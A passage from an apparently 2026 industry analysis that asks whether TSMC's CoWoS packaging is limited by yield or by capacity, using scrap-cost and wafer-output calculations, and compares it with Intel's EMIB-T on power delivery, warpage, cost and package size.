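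TSMC has since passed this size. Its 5.5-reticle CoWoS is in volume production, with a reported yield of 98% to 99%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). The 2023 warning correctly identified the difficulty, but it is not evidence of a yield problem in 2026.

Warpage will return as packages grow, and it isn't unique to TSMC. Ahmad and colleagues saw that a 240 by 240 millimetre package Intel brought to ECTC was severely bent. TSMC presented only three papers there, compared with Intel's twelve and Samsung's eleven, so most of what outsiders learned in 2026 about the newest packaging problems came from other companies. In one of its papers, TSMC tested a system that pumps coolant directly over the processor silicon. It built the system on CoWoS-R partly because that version tolerates warpage better.

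### How small losses add up

Losses multiply across the packaging steps just as they do across the bonds in an HBM stack. If the steps fail independently of one another, the packaging yield Y is the product of their separate yields:

Y = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ

The B200 has ten main parts to attach: two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If each attachment succeeds 99.8% of the time, all ten succeed in about 98% of packages (0.998¹⁰). At 99% each, all ten succeed in only about 90%. Thinning, dicing and mounting on the substrate also cause losses, so to reach 98% for the whole process, TSMC needs a success rate above 99.8% for each attachment.

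TSMC's planned 14-reticle package would have about ten processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. By the same formula, if each part attached correctly 99.8% of the time, all 30 would attach correctly in only 94% of packages. To get back to 98%, TSMC would have to raise the rate per part to about 99.93%, cutting failures by two-thirds.

Real failures are not fully independent. A badly warped module may have dozens of open joints, but only one package is lost. When failures cluster like this, the overall yield is higher than the formula predicts from the failure rate of single joints. The formula is more useful for failures that occur at separate steps and have different causes, such as a scratch on the interposer and a crack from dicing.

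### What a failed package costs

To deliver one good package, TSMC has to start 1/Y packages on average. The number that fail for each good one is 1/Y − 1, or (1 − Y)/Y. If C is the value of the parts and work lost in each failure, the scrap cost per good package is

C(1 − Y)/Y

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, published by December 2025, estimates that the processor dies in a B200 cost about $900, the HBM $2,900 and the packaging $1,100, or $4,900 together. In July 2026 TrendForce cited a forecast by the investment firm Bernstein that HBM4, the newest memory, would reach $53 a gigabyte by 2027. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin accelerator would cost about $15,300, before counting its processor dies or packaging.

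| Packaging yield | Scrap cost as a share of C | B200 (C = $4,900) | Memory in one Rubin at the 2027 price ($15,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | $544 | $1,700 |
| 98% | 2.0% | $100 | $312 |
| 99% | 1.0% | $49 | $155 |

Shah's complaint about high scrap costs therefore depends heavily on the yield. At a 98% yield, scrap adds about $100 to the cost of each good B200, which reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If each lost package were worth $4,900, scrap across Counterpoint's five-year forecast would cost about $13 billion. Valuing each lost package at its full selling price would raise that to $40 billion.

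Epoch AI's own estimate of B200 scrap is much higher, at about $1,000 per good unit, with a range of $420 to $1,700, because it assumed a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. It applied the loss only to the dies and memory, worth $3,800, since its packaging cost already included failures. With the same method, a 98% yield would give about $78. Because the $1,000 depends on an assumed yield, it isn't evidence that the yield is low.

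HBM accounts for a growing share of the value lost when a package fails. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. When HBM is scarce, the chip's designer may also lose the sale of another accelerator, because it can't easily buy eight more stacks to replace the scrapped ones.

TSMC can reduce these losses by finding faults before it attaches the costly parts. Suppose 5% of the interposers for the B200 are faulty. If TSMC finds the faults before bonding, it loses only the interposers. If it finds them afterwards, it also loses $3,800 of processor dies and memory with each faulty interposer, which adds $200 to the cost of every good package. This is the advantage of making the interposer first, which packaging engineers call "chip-last".

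Manufacturers attach the B200's power-delivery hardware and other auxiliary parts only after the package has passed its final test, according to Epoch AI, so a failed package doesn't waste them. TSMC can't wait that long to add the HBM, because in CoWoS the memory has to be in place before moulding, thinning, dicing and mounting on the substrate. A failure in any of those steps wastes all of the package's HBM stacks.

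## Is TSMC short of yield or of capacity?

Outsiders can't count the packages that fail on TSMC's lines, so most of the evidence on yield comes from TSMC. There is more public evidence on capacity, including how much the company spends, how full its order book is and how much work goes to other firms.

### The yields TSMC reports

After the Hsinchu session of TSMC's technology forum on 14 May 2026, Chen reported that CoWoS yields had passed 98%. According to TrendForce, TSMC said at the OCP APAC Summit, a data-centre hardware conference, that 5.5-reticle CoWoS was in volume production, with yields consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products and as high as 99% in some cases. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October earnings call, Wei gave no number but called the yield on packages of about this size very good and said customers were very satisfied.

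The summit figure is the most useful of these because it covers a very large package and more than one product. If TSMC were having trouble with large packages in general, the figure should reflect it. But TSMC measured the yield itself, and it had a reason to present CoWoS favorably because Intel is courting the same customers. TrendForce's account also doesn't identify the products or their memory generation, so it is unclear whether they include Rubin, which has eight HBM4 stacks.

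The lower yield figures for Blackwell don't contradict TSMC's figures for 2026. Nvidia's low yield dates from 2024, before the mask change, and Epoch AI's range for the B200 is an assumption.

A small yield problem could easily go unnoticed in TSMC's accounts. Packaging brought in slightly over 10% of its revenue in 2025, and management expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript of the January call. At 13%, packaging would have brought in about $5.2 billion of TSMC's $40.2 billion second-quarter revenue. Redoing 3% of that work without charge would cost at most $160 million, or 0.4% of revenue, and TSMC's gross margin moves by more than that every quarter.

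A large yield loss would be harder to hide. At a 75% yield, TSMC would have to start a third more packages to make the same sales, and the extra work would be worth about 4% of revenue at its usual prices. Gross margin rose by 1.5 points in the second quarter, to 67.7%, then fell to 66.4% in the third, which TSMC attributed mainly to the start of 2-nanometre production. This is only modest evidence against a large loss, because customers may bear part of the cost of failed packages.

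### Losses that a packaging yield can miss

A packaging yield of 98% doesn't necessarily mean that 98% of the places on an interposer wafer end up as good accelerators. If TSMC finds a faulty interposer before bonding and throws it away, no package has failed, but the interposer has still used part of a wafer. If TSMC discarded 10% of its interposers and 98% of the rest became working packages, only about 88% of the places on the wafer would produce something TSMC could ship (0.90 × 0.98).

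This loss would look like a capacity shortage to outsiders, although a defect causes it. It matters less for CoWoS-L, where TSMC doesn't have to scrap a whole interposer because of a bad bridge, though the wiring TSMC adds afterwards can still fail.

If a package bends too far when an assembly contractor mounts the module on its substrate, the loss may appear in the contractor's yield instead of TSMC's. A package can also pass the final test and fail months later in a data centre. TSMC's published figures don't show how it counts any of these cases, so the true loss could be somewhat larger than 2%.

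### How full the lines are

The best public figure for CoWoS capacity is an old Deloitte projection, cited in longyield's newsletter article *tsmc at the center of the ai boom*. Deloitte projected that capacity would double from about 35,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 70,000 by the end of 2025, and grow further in 2026. On its July earnings call, TSMC gave no wafer figures for CoWoS in 2026 or 2027.

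More capacity has not ended the shortage. In October 2025, management said that wafer production and packaging for AI were both tight, and that it was still working to narrow the gap between supply and demand in 2026, according to statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Nine months later, Wei again said TSMC was working very hard to narrow the gap.

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took most of the CoWoS supply in 2025. In August 2026 TrendForce said CoWoS orders were fully booked. Server processors are now competing for the same lines. *TSMC Can't Keep Up With CoWoS Demand* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that AMD uses CoWoS for Venice, its next server CPU, as well as for its accelerators.

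TSMC hasn't said when the lines will have spare capacity again. On the July call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027. Wei offered no guarantee, but expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip before then (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

Orders can exaggerate a shortage, since customers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more. Wei evidently allows for this. He told analysts that he believed every customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks construction progress at its customers' data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage. It decided to expand even after making these checks.

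In July TSMC raised its 2026 budget for buildings and equipment to between $60 billion and $64 billion, up from between $52 billion and $56 billion in January. Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items get 10% to 20% of this, or between $6 billion and $12.8 billion. Wei declined to give a figure for packaging alone, partly because TSMC moves money to whichever step is holding up the rest. Some of the increase reflects higher prices for machines, so the rise in spending overstates the growth in capacity.

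Testing is one of the steps causing delays. Wei said that some customers' products needed more testers than expected and that testers were in short supply. A finished package that has to wait for a tester reaches the customer late even if it isn't defective, so someone outside TSMC who saw only the late delivery might suspect a yield problem.

TSMC runs five packaging and testing plants in Taiwan and plans two in Arizona, according to Mujtaba. On the July call, TSMC said it was building 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years and promised another $100 billion for Arizona. Both expansions cover leading-edge wafers and packaging. Wei expected the Arizona money to pay for four or more plants but gave no firm schedule.

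By October demand had risen again. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44% but left its capital spending budget unchanged. TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre wafer capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 张. Some of those wafers will be made into accelerators, which will also need packaging.

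### Wei's welcome to other packagers

In July, Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked Wei how TSMC would respond to growing interest in EMIB-T, the newest version of Intel's packaging method. Wei answered that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed alternatives that would take some of the load off TSMC. Later coverage overstated his praise for Intel's technology, which he said looked good "according to the newspaper".

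Haas Liu of Bank of America then asked whether Intel could use packaging as a way into TSMC's wafer business. Wei said the two businesses were different, and pointed out that the assembly contractor ASE had not become a competitor in wafers. He said packaging was still "in shortage mode", and that more packaging elsewhere would help customers use the wafers they buy from TSMC.

The remark can't rule out a yield problem, because an executive who had one would also prefer to talk about capacity. But if TSMC's lines were half empty and customers were leaving because too many packages failed, Wei would have little reason to send them to Intel.

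In October, however, Wei said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others and wanted every opportunity it could handle. He was summing up TSMC's plans for more wafer capacity, so he wasn't necessarily withdrawing his earlier welcome. But his remark suggests that the welcome depends on the shortage, and that TSMC may compete harder for packaging orders once it has the capacity.

### Work that goes to assembly contractors

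Assembly contractors are getting some of the work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. Mujtaba, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, names ASE, SPIL, Powertech and KYEC as beneficiaries of the overflow. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC's assembly contractors (OSATs) were adding capacity. In October, *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (三立新聞網), reported that TSMC had found another company to help with CoWoS, apparently the American foundry GlobalFoundries. Some work is also reportedly going to Intel's plants in Malaysia.

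Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other designers were still short of chips in July because supply of TSMC's advanced wafers was tight, as was capacity on its CoWoS lines. Demand was moving to other foundries, assembly and testing firms, and plants abroad.

Overflow alone doesn't show whether TSMC is short of yield or of capacity. A packager with a low yield has to start more packages to deliver the same number, which fills its lines and sends work elsewhere, just as high demand does. The two can be distinguished by the share of capacity that failed packages use, which is 2% at a 98% yield.

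### What a higher yield would add

The number of good packages a line delivers in a month is

good packages = W × n × Y

where W is the number of interposer wafers it processes, n is the number of packages per wafer and Y is the packaging yield.

At Deloitte's figure of 70,000 wafers a month, and assuming 15 interposers per wafer, TSMC would produce 997,500 good packages a month at a 95% yield and 1,029,000 at 98%. The higher yield adds 31,500 packages, or about 3%. TSMC could get the same gain at a 95% yield by processing about 2,200 more wafers a month. The doubling that Deloitte projected would add 35,000 wafers a month, nearly 16 times as many.

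Package size has a much larger effect than these three points of yield. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing that by the area of an interposer gives an upper limit on n, but fewer fit because interposers are rectangular and the wafer is round. The table also gives the number of whole square interposers that fit in straight rows, with a 3-millimetre margin at the wafer's edge.

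| Interposer size (reticles) | Area (square millimetres) | Upper limit per wafer, by area | Whole squares that fit | Share of wafer used by the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2,831 | about 25 | 17 | 68% |
| 5.5 | 4,719 | about 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 9.5 | 8,151 | 8 | 5 | 58% |
| 14 | 12,012 | 5 | 3 | 51% |

Based on area alone, a customer who moves from 3.3-reticle to 5.5-reticle packages gets 40% fewer packages from the same number of wafers. At the smaller size, defects would have to cut the yield from 98% to 59% to cause the same loss. Moving from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles reduces the number of packages by another 42%.

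This comparison slightly overstates the loss from large packages, because each one holds more processors and memory, so a customer needs fewer of them for the same computing power. But larger packages still waste more silicon around the edge of the wafer. Square interposers of 9.5 reticles use 58% of the wafer, compared with 67% at 5.5 reticles, so each wafer carries about 14% less usable area. At 14 reticles, it carries about 24% less than at 5.5. Even by this measure, the loss is several times larger than the 3% gained by raising the yield from 95% to 98%.

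TSMC is working on a remedy called CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A panel 300 millimetres square would have only 27% more area than the wafer, but it would hold nine square interposers of 9.5 reticles, while the wafer holds five. In July Wei said a cheaper alternative to CoWoS would need about another year before TSMC could use it for customers' products. In October he described CoPoS as a way to control future costs.

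### How low the yield would have to be

The formula can also be used in reverse to find what yield could produce a shortage as large as the one TSMC describes. TSMC hasn't published the size of its packaging gap. On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei wouldn't confirm a number, but called the gap very big. Earlier in the call, he had said of packaging that "the gap is bigger", apparently meaning bigger than for wafers.

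If demand for packages is 30% above what TSMC delivers and defects are the only reason, removing every defect would raise output by 30%, so only 77% of packages would work today (1 ÷ 1.3). For a gap of 50%, the yield would have to be 67%. In either case, TSMC's reported yield would have to be wrong by more than 20 points. The hidden losses described above could explain part of the difference, but the interposer losses alone would have to exceed 20%.

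If the 98% figure is right, a perfect yield would add only 2% to output. In January TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow at an annual rate in the mid to high 50s per cent over five years, and Wei said in July that the outlook had become stronger. Demand growing at 55% a year would absorb the extra output in about 17 days.

### The best case for "yield risk"

Shah and the other analysts could still be right about particular products, because a new product with a much lower yield may barely change the company-wide average. For example, if one new accelerator made up 5% of TSMC's packages and had a yield of 80%, while everything else had a yield of 99%, the overall yield would still be 98.05%.

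This would be a serious problem for the company that ordered the new accelerator. Raising the accelerator's yield to 98% would give the company 22.5% more chips from the same number of starts, so it would have good reason to complain of yield issues at TSMC and to look for another packager. But the same improvement would raise TSMC's total output by less than 1%.

TSMC's summit figure, a yield above 98% across several products, makes this less likely for those products. It doesn't show that a product just entering production will have a similar yield. Xilinx's first CoWoS parts and Blackwell both had low yields early on, and HBM4's wider interface is a reason to expect some losses on the first accelerators that use it.

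The risk also grows with package size. TSMC is still developing versions of about 9 and 14 reticles, according to 张, so we can't tell from its record at 5.5 reticles what their yield will be in volume production. Larger packages have more parts to attach and tend to warp more, and each failure wastes more memory.

These are good reasons for a customer to ask TSMC hard questions about yield before ordering a very large package, and perhaps to try a second supplier. They don't explain why CoWoS was fully booked in August 2026. On the available numbers, the shortage is overwhelmingly one of capacity. That judgement requires TSMC's yield figures to be only roughly right. If the true yield were 90%, eliminating every defect would raise output by only 11%, well short of the 30% to 50% that analysts were assuming for advanced wafers.

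## How does Intel's EMIB differ from TSMC's CoWoS?

CoWoS-L and EMIB both connect neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges, but Intel embeds its bridges in the package substrate instead of using an interposer. EMIB therefore has one fewer layer and avoids several of the steps in which TSMC can ruin a set of working processors and memory, but it needs a much more precise substrate.

### How Intel builds an EMIB package

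Intel first makes the bridges, which have several layers of fine wiring. Mark Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, says in *Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry* that about 90% of the wafer's area becomes usable bridges, because small pieces leave little waste at the wafer's round edge.

The next steps take place in a substrate factory, on large rectangular panels. The factory makes a cavity wherever the edges of two chips will meet and fixes a bridge inside it with adhesive. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) explains that the factory then adds more insulating film and copper on top. After that, it cuts the panel into separate substrates.

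The bump sites on the finished surface are close together above the bridges and further apart everywhere else. On Sapphire Rapids, an Intel server CPU, the spacing is 55 micrometres above the bridges and 100 elsewhere, according to Patel (2022) in *Advanced Packaging Part 3*. A full interposer doesn't allow this division, because all signals and power have to pass through it.

Intel also bonds the chips differently. TSMC places all the dies, then melts all their solder at once in an oven. Intel mostly uses thermocompression bonding, in which a machine picks up one die, presses it into place and heats it from above. The substrate stays cooler and bends less, and the pressure makes the joints more even. But the method is slower and needs more expensive machines. According to Patel in 2022, a thermocompression machine bonds 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and costs about $1.25 million, while an ordinary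 machine handles 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and costs $450,000. An accelerator with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks needs ten placements, so one thermocompression machine could assemble 50 to 100 accelerators an hour. An Intel engineer told Patel that for expensive chips, avoiding losses was worth far more than the machines cost.

In EMIB, once the processor and memory are on the substrate, little remains except underfill, a lid or stiffener, and the final test. In CoWoS, the memory is also exposed to the thinning, sawing and mounting that follow bonding. The benefit of avoiding those steps depends on how often they fail. If TSMC's reported 98% yield covers them, removing them could save at most two packages in a hundred.

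### Getting power past the bridge

Power reaches a chip from below, through the substrate. In the original EMIB, which Intel has produced in volume since 2017, the bridges have no vertical connections, so power can't pass through them. Current for the circuits above a bridge has to come up beside it and then travel sideways. This longer path has more resistance, which increases the voltage drop (current multiplied by resistance). Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs*, based on an interview with Intel's Rahul Manepalli, calls the path "cantilevered" and attributes large voltage drops to it.

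This arrangement is worst for memory because the circuits that drive the HBM wires sit along the processor's edge, directly above the bridge, and HBM4 has twice as many data wires as HBM3E. Intel left out vertical connections to keep the bridges simple and cheap, which was acceptable for its server CPUs. The design was inadequate for accelerators with HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*, published in April 2026.

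Intel has developed two newer versions of EMIB. EMIB-M adds capacitors to the bridge, which steady the voltage by storing a little charge close to the circuits and releasing it when the circuits suddenly draw more current. The main current still has to go around the bridge. EMIB-T keeps the capacitors and adds through-silicon vias, the copper-filled holes that HBM stacks also use, so that current can go straight up through the bridge. It also has a copper mesh that shields the signals from electrical noise.

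At ECTC in 2026, Intel reported that EMIB-T's vertical connections cut the steady voltage drop by 68% to 80% compared with conventional EMIB (Ahmad et al.). If a conventional design lost 50 millivolts before reaching the memory circuits, EMIB-T would lose between 10 and 16. The capacitors reduce voltage swings when the current changes rapidly. Intel says they lower the power network's impedance, which determines the size of those swings, by more than 82%. Both figures compare one Intel design with another, so they don't show whether EMIB-T delivers power better than CoWoS-L.

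The improvement makes the bridge much more complicated. The one Intel showed has ten metal layers, four of them for signals. It also needs connections on its underside, which *Accelerating Next-Generation EMIB-T Packaging*, by the chip-design software company Synopsys, lists among the new features. Older bridges only had to line up with the wiring above them, but an EMIB-T bridge also has to line up with the copper below.

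### EMIB-T compared with CoWoS-L

**Wiring density.** Granite Rapids, a more recent Intel server CPU, has bumps 45 micrometres apart above its bridges, about the same as on a typical silicon interposer. By mid-2026 Intel had validated a spacing of about 35 micrometres on a package with two reticles of silicon, which fits 65% more bumps into the same area. Ahmad and colleagues report that it aimed to certify this spacing for 4.5 reticles by the end of the year. Intel is also testing a spacing of 25 micrometres, which would more than triple the density of Granite Rapids, on a package with two large dies and a single bridge. The finest wires in TSMC's CoWoS-L bridges are 0.8 micrometres wide and the same distance apart. On these numbers, neither method has an obvious lead in the wiring that today's HBM requires.

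**Bandwidth.** Intel simulated an EMIB-T link to HBM4E at 12 gigabits a second per wire. The receiver could reliably read each bit for about 56 of the 83 picoseconds it lasts, or 67%, and a simple correction circuit raised that share to about 72.5%. In a simulation at 16 gigabits a second, the share stayed above 60% after a small change to the circuits. With 2,048 data wires, each stack would get 3.1 terabytes a second at the lower speed and 4.1 at the higher. At the same conference, Samsung presented a full silicon interposer for HBM4E at up to 12 gigabits a second per wire, so Intel's bridges should not limit the memory at that speed.

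TSMC is ahead of Intel in power delivery. CoWoS-L already has copper columns that carry power up through the interposer, and TSMC has used deep-trench capacitors in products to hold more charge in a given area. According to Ahmad and colleagues, TSMC is also further along with voltage regulators inside the package and with bridges that contain working circuits. Intel has shown designs for some of these features, but Ahmad and colleagues had not seen its capacitors embedded in the substrate of a shipping EMIB product.

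**Warpage.** EMIB has no large interposer to expand and contract against the substrate, so each die moves separately. After cooling by 200 degrees, the substrate would have shrunk about 40 micrometres more than the silicon at the edge of a full-size die, 16.5 millimetres from the centre, and about 70 micrometres more at the end of a 58-millimetre interposer. EMIB's smaller shift is not a clear advantage, because its bumps are closer together. Its finest bumps are 45 micrometres apart, so a 40-micrometre shift would carry one most of the way to its neighbour, while the C4 bumps under TSMC's interposer are at least 100 micrometres apart.

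Thermocompression bonding reduces the problem because the substrate doesn't get as hot. In 2025 Intel also described a version of the process for large packages that keeps the die and the substrate closer in temperature. But a very large package can bend badly even without an interposer, as the 240-millimetre sample at ECTC did.

### Silicon and cost

Gardner says EMIB's bridges use 90% of a wafer, while interposers larger than eight reticles use as little as 60%. The 60% figure is reasonable, since square interposers of 9.5 reticles would fill 58% of a wafer.

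EMIB uses much less silicon than CoWoS-S. Intel expects a 12-reticle package to need 30 or more bridges. If each measured 3 by 18 millimetres, like the one in its 25-micrometre test, 30 would take about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, a sixth of what a solid interposer would need. EMIB doesn't have the same advantage over CoWoS-L, which also uses silicon only in its bridges. Most of what TSMC wastes at the edge of a CoWoS-L wafer is moulding compound and copper, and Gardner concedes that bridges for such interposers can be made efficiently. Intel's advantage over CoWoS-L is mainly that EMIB doesn't take up capacity on round-wafer packaging lines with large rectangular interposers.

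The investment firm Bernstein estimates that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on an accelerator like Rubin. Tom's Hardware cited these figures in April 2026, when the cost of EMIB-T, a more complicated bridge, was still uncertain because it had not yet shipped in any commercial product.

If EMIB costs $250 and CoWoS costs $950, EMIB saves $700. At Bernstein's 2027 memory price, lost HBM adds $312 to the cost of each good Rubin if the packaging yield is 98%. If Intel's yield were 94%, lost HBM would add $977, which is $665 more and nearly cancels the saving. At a slightly lower yield, EMIB would be the more expensive option despite its lower packaging price.

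Futurum Group's *Packaging the AI Frontier* (2026), which relies on Intel's figures, says high-yield packaging can save much more, up to 21.6% of the cost of making an accelerator. Futurum, which advises companies named in the paper, gets this figure by removing packaging losses from a case in which they are very high. It cites Epoch AI's model of the B200, which assumes a yield of 65% to 95%. At a 98% yield, eliminating every failure would save only about 1.6% of the B200's production cost.

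### Whose packages will be larger?

Both companies give the sizes of their planned packages in reticles, but TSMC counts the area of the interposer, while Intel counts the silicon on top of the substrate. Intel's 120 by 120 millimetre package holds about nine reticles of silicon, although the whole package covers nearly 17.

This makes Intel's numbers look slightly worse than they should. If the ten or so processor dies in TSMC's 14-reticle package were all full-size and its 20 HBM stacks were as large as today's HBM4, the silicon would add up to 13.3 reticles.

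| Year | TSMC: area of interposer | Intel: area of silicon on the package |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 reticles, in volume production | more than 8 |
| 2027 | 9.5, with 12 or more HBM stacks | – |
| 2028 | 14, with about 20 HBM stacks | more than 12, with 16 or more HBM stacks |
| 2029 | more than 14, with up to 24 HBM stacks | – |

In April 2025, TSMC announced plans for a 9.5-reticle package in 2027. A year later, TSMC (2026) listed a 14-reticle package for 2028 and a larger one for 2029, but didn't mention the 9.5-reticle package. TSMC was still developing a package of about nine reticles in October 2026, so 2027 remains the best available date for it. Reports of "over 14 reticles by 2029", such as one on the trade site SemiWiki, refer to the larger 2029 package, not to a delay in the 14-reticle one.

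Under the new plan, TSMC's size limit would be slightly higher than Intel's in 2028. This makes a common claim about Intel out of date. Earlier in April 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that Intel's 12 reticles would beat TSMC's planned limit of 9.5, which was true under the old plan.

In early 2026, Intel put EMIB's size at more than six reticles and expected it to exceed eight during the year. On 4 December, Intel said it had begun making the first batches of a package about 120 millimetres square, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Intel has therefore reached the size it planned for 2026, but only in first batches, while TSMC makes its smaller package in volume.

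Current accelerators don't need the largest sizes on either list. Futurum Group estimates that Nvidia's Rubin takes up about 5.3 reticles and AMD's MI455X about 7. It expects Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next version, to approach 11 and to need more than one interposer. Size is therefore a better reason to consider Intel for a product planned for 2027 or 2028 than for one already in production.

### The substrate becomes the precision part

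EMIB puts the fine connections in the substrate, whose resin and glass fibre move a lot during manufacturing. A 10-degree temperature change shifts the end of a 240-millimetre piece by about 18 micrometres relative to its centre. The bumps above a bridge are only 45 micrometres apart, so the factory has to measure these shifts and correct for them in every layer.

In a summary of Intel's 2026 conference papers, Lori Scott of Intel Foundry writes that organic substrates warp and shift during processing and are reaching their limit. Intel's long-term solution is a glass core, which stays flatter. For very large organic panels, Intel is evaluating more advanced lithography to keep the layers aligned.

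Each additional bridge also makes a defective substrate more likely. At a success rate of 99.8% per bridge, 94% of substrates with 30 bridges would be good. A bad substrate is less expensive than a failed package because a test can catch it before processors and memory are attached. The substrate maker bears the loss first and will presumably recover it through the price. A weak connection that passes the test is much more expensive because the HBM is lost too.

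Rejected substrates also use up capacity that the industry is short of. TrendForce reports that in August 2026 Jun He, who heads advanced packaging at TSMC, named memory and ABF substrates as bottlenecks and expected substrates to stay in short supply for several years. (ABF is the insulating film between the copper layers.) He also said that companies were buying from more suppliers to get enough, and that differences in how the suppliers' materials bend and expand made assembly harder to control. This variation affects TSMC too, but Intel is more exposed because its finest bumps sit directly on the substrate, with no interposer in between.

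### Which accelerators move first?

The usual view in late 2025 was that custom accelerators would try EMIB first and GPUs with a lot of HBM would stay on CoWoS. TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction with AI ASIC, Smartphone Clients* (2025) attributes this view to the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, which said EMIB's lower cost and flexible layout suited custom chips and inference processors, which run trained models. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity reportedly stretched due to AI demand* says EMIB had enough bandwidth for inference accelerators and network chips, but CoWoS was technically superior.

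Part of this argument was weak from the start. An inference processor rereads the model for every token, so it may depend on memory speed even more than a GPU used for training. The argument was stronger for the original EMIB, where the power supply limited how designers could use HBM.

Intel's 2026 results remove most of the remaining technical case for choosing CoWoS over EMIB. Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second from eight HBM stacks, or 10.7 gigabits a second on each data wire, and Intel's simulated EMIB-T link is faster. The connection between two processor dies doesn't look like an obstacle either. Blackwell's dies exchange 10 terabytes a second, which would take 2,500 wires at 32 gigabits a second, a speed Intel gave for EMIB-T in 2025. Along a 33-millimetre edge, that is about 76 wires per millimetre, fewer than the roughly 186 that HBM4 needs.

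These results come only from Intel, and a simulation can't show how thousands of real packages will behave. The December announcement is stronger evidence, because Intel also said it had validated HBM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for its 120-millimetre class of package. A GPU designer could still reasonably wait, because TSMC has made CoWoS-L in volume since 2024, while EMIB-T is only starting.

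Custom accelerators may well move to EMIB before GPUs do, for reasons that have little to do with bandwidth. Nvidia secured more than 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2025 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which gives other designers more reason to consider other suppliers. Futurum Group notes that custom accelerators tend to be smaller than the leading GPUs, so they place fewer demands on a new packaging method. If this explanation is right, GPUs could follow once Intel has a production record, even if EMIB's bridges don't improve further.

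### What a customer has to redesign

The bumps on a processor have to match what lies beneath them. A die designed for EMIB has fine bumps above the bridges and coarser ones elsewhere, and one of Intel's recent test packages combines spacings of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres. A designer who starts from a CoWoS layout would normally have to move the bumps and redraw the top metal layers that feed them, which requires new masks for part of the processor. The HBM can stay the same because JEDEC fixes the position of its connections.

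The substrate also needs a new design, with new bridges and a new power network. The customer then has to check signals, heat and bending again, and repeat the reliability tests. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to publish its packaging conditions six quarters before a product enters volume production and to settle the scope of the tests a year before production. If Intel needs a similar lead time, a designer who wants EMIB-T packages at the end of 2027 had to choose the method by about the middle of 2026.

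EMIB-T should make the change easier than the original EMIB did. Intel's technology brief says its structure allows conversion from other packaging methods, probably because memory circuits designed for an interposer draw power from directly below, and EMIB-T can supply it there. Gardner goes further, saying Intel's open approach lets customers move designs "without major modifications". Tom's Hardware was more cautious and listed substrate qualification and die compatibility as difficulties. It noted that Intel claimed to have aligned its design rules with TSMC and the memory makers, but that nobody had tested this at scale.

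Tom's Hardware also wrote that Intel had confirmed moving some CoWoS designs to Foveros "without modification". Foveros is Intel's family of methods for stacking chips on a base or an interposer. The claim is plausible because the standard version, Foveros-S, has a silicon interposer, much like CoWoS-S. Gardner's *Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Enables Next-Gen Technologies and Capacity* describes two other versions: Foveros-R, which uses wiring layers instead of silicon, and Foveros-B, which adds bridges. They correspond roughly to CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L. If Intel's interposer has bumps in the same places as TSMC's, the processor die could stay as it is. Intel would still have to make the interposer and package to its own manufacturing rules, so "without modification" probably refers only to the chips.

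Gardner himself claimed less. In March 2025 he told EE Times that Intel was already producing chips once designed for CoWoS that "are now designed for manufacture with either EMIB or Foveros", which suggests that at least some of the designs changed. He didn't name the products, say how many went to each method or mention HBM. Tom's Hardware later took the remark as confirmation that designs were moving from TSMC to standard EMIB, but all of them could have gone to Foveros. Even if a chip moved to Foveros unchanged, that would be poor evidence that a customer can move an HBM4 accelerator to EMIB-T without redesigning it, because Foveros keeps the interposer that EMIB-T removes.

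## Can Intel make EMIB-T packages at a high enough yield?

No one knows EMIB-T's packaging yield in volume production, because Intel doesn't plan to raise output until 2027. The percentages that analysts and trade publications quote are validation yields and substrate yields, and neither predicts the packaging yield on its own. A validation yield is the share of test packages that work while a process is still in development. A substrate yield is the share of package substrates that are usable before any chips are attached.

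### What the 90% figure measures

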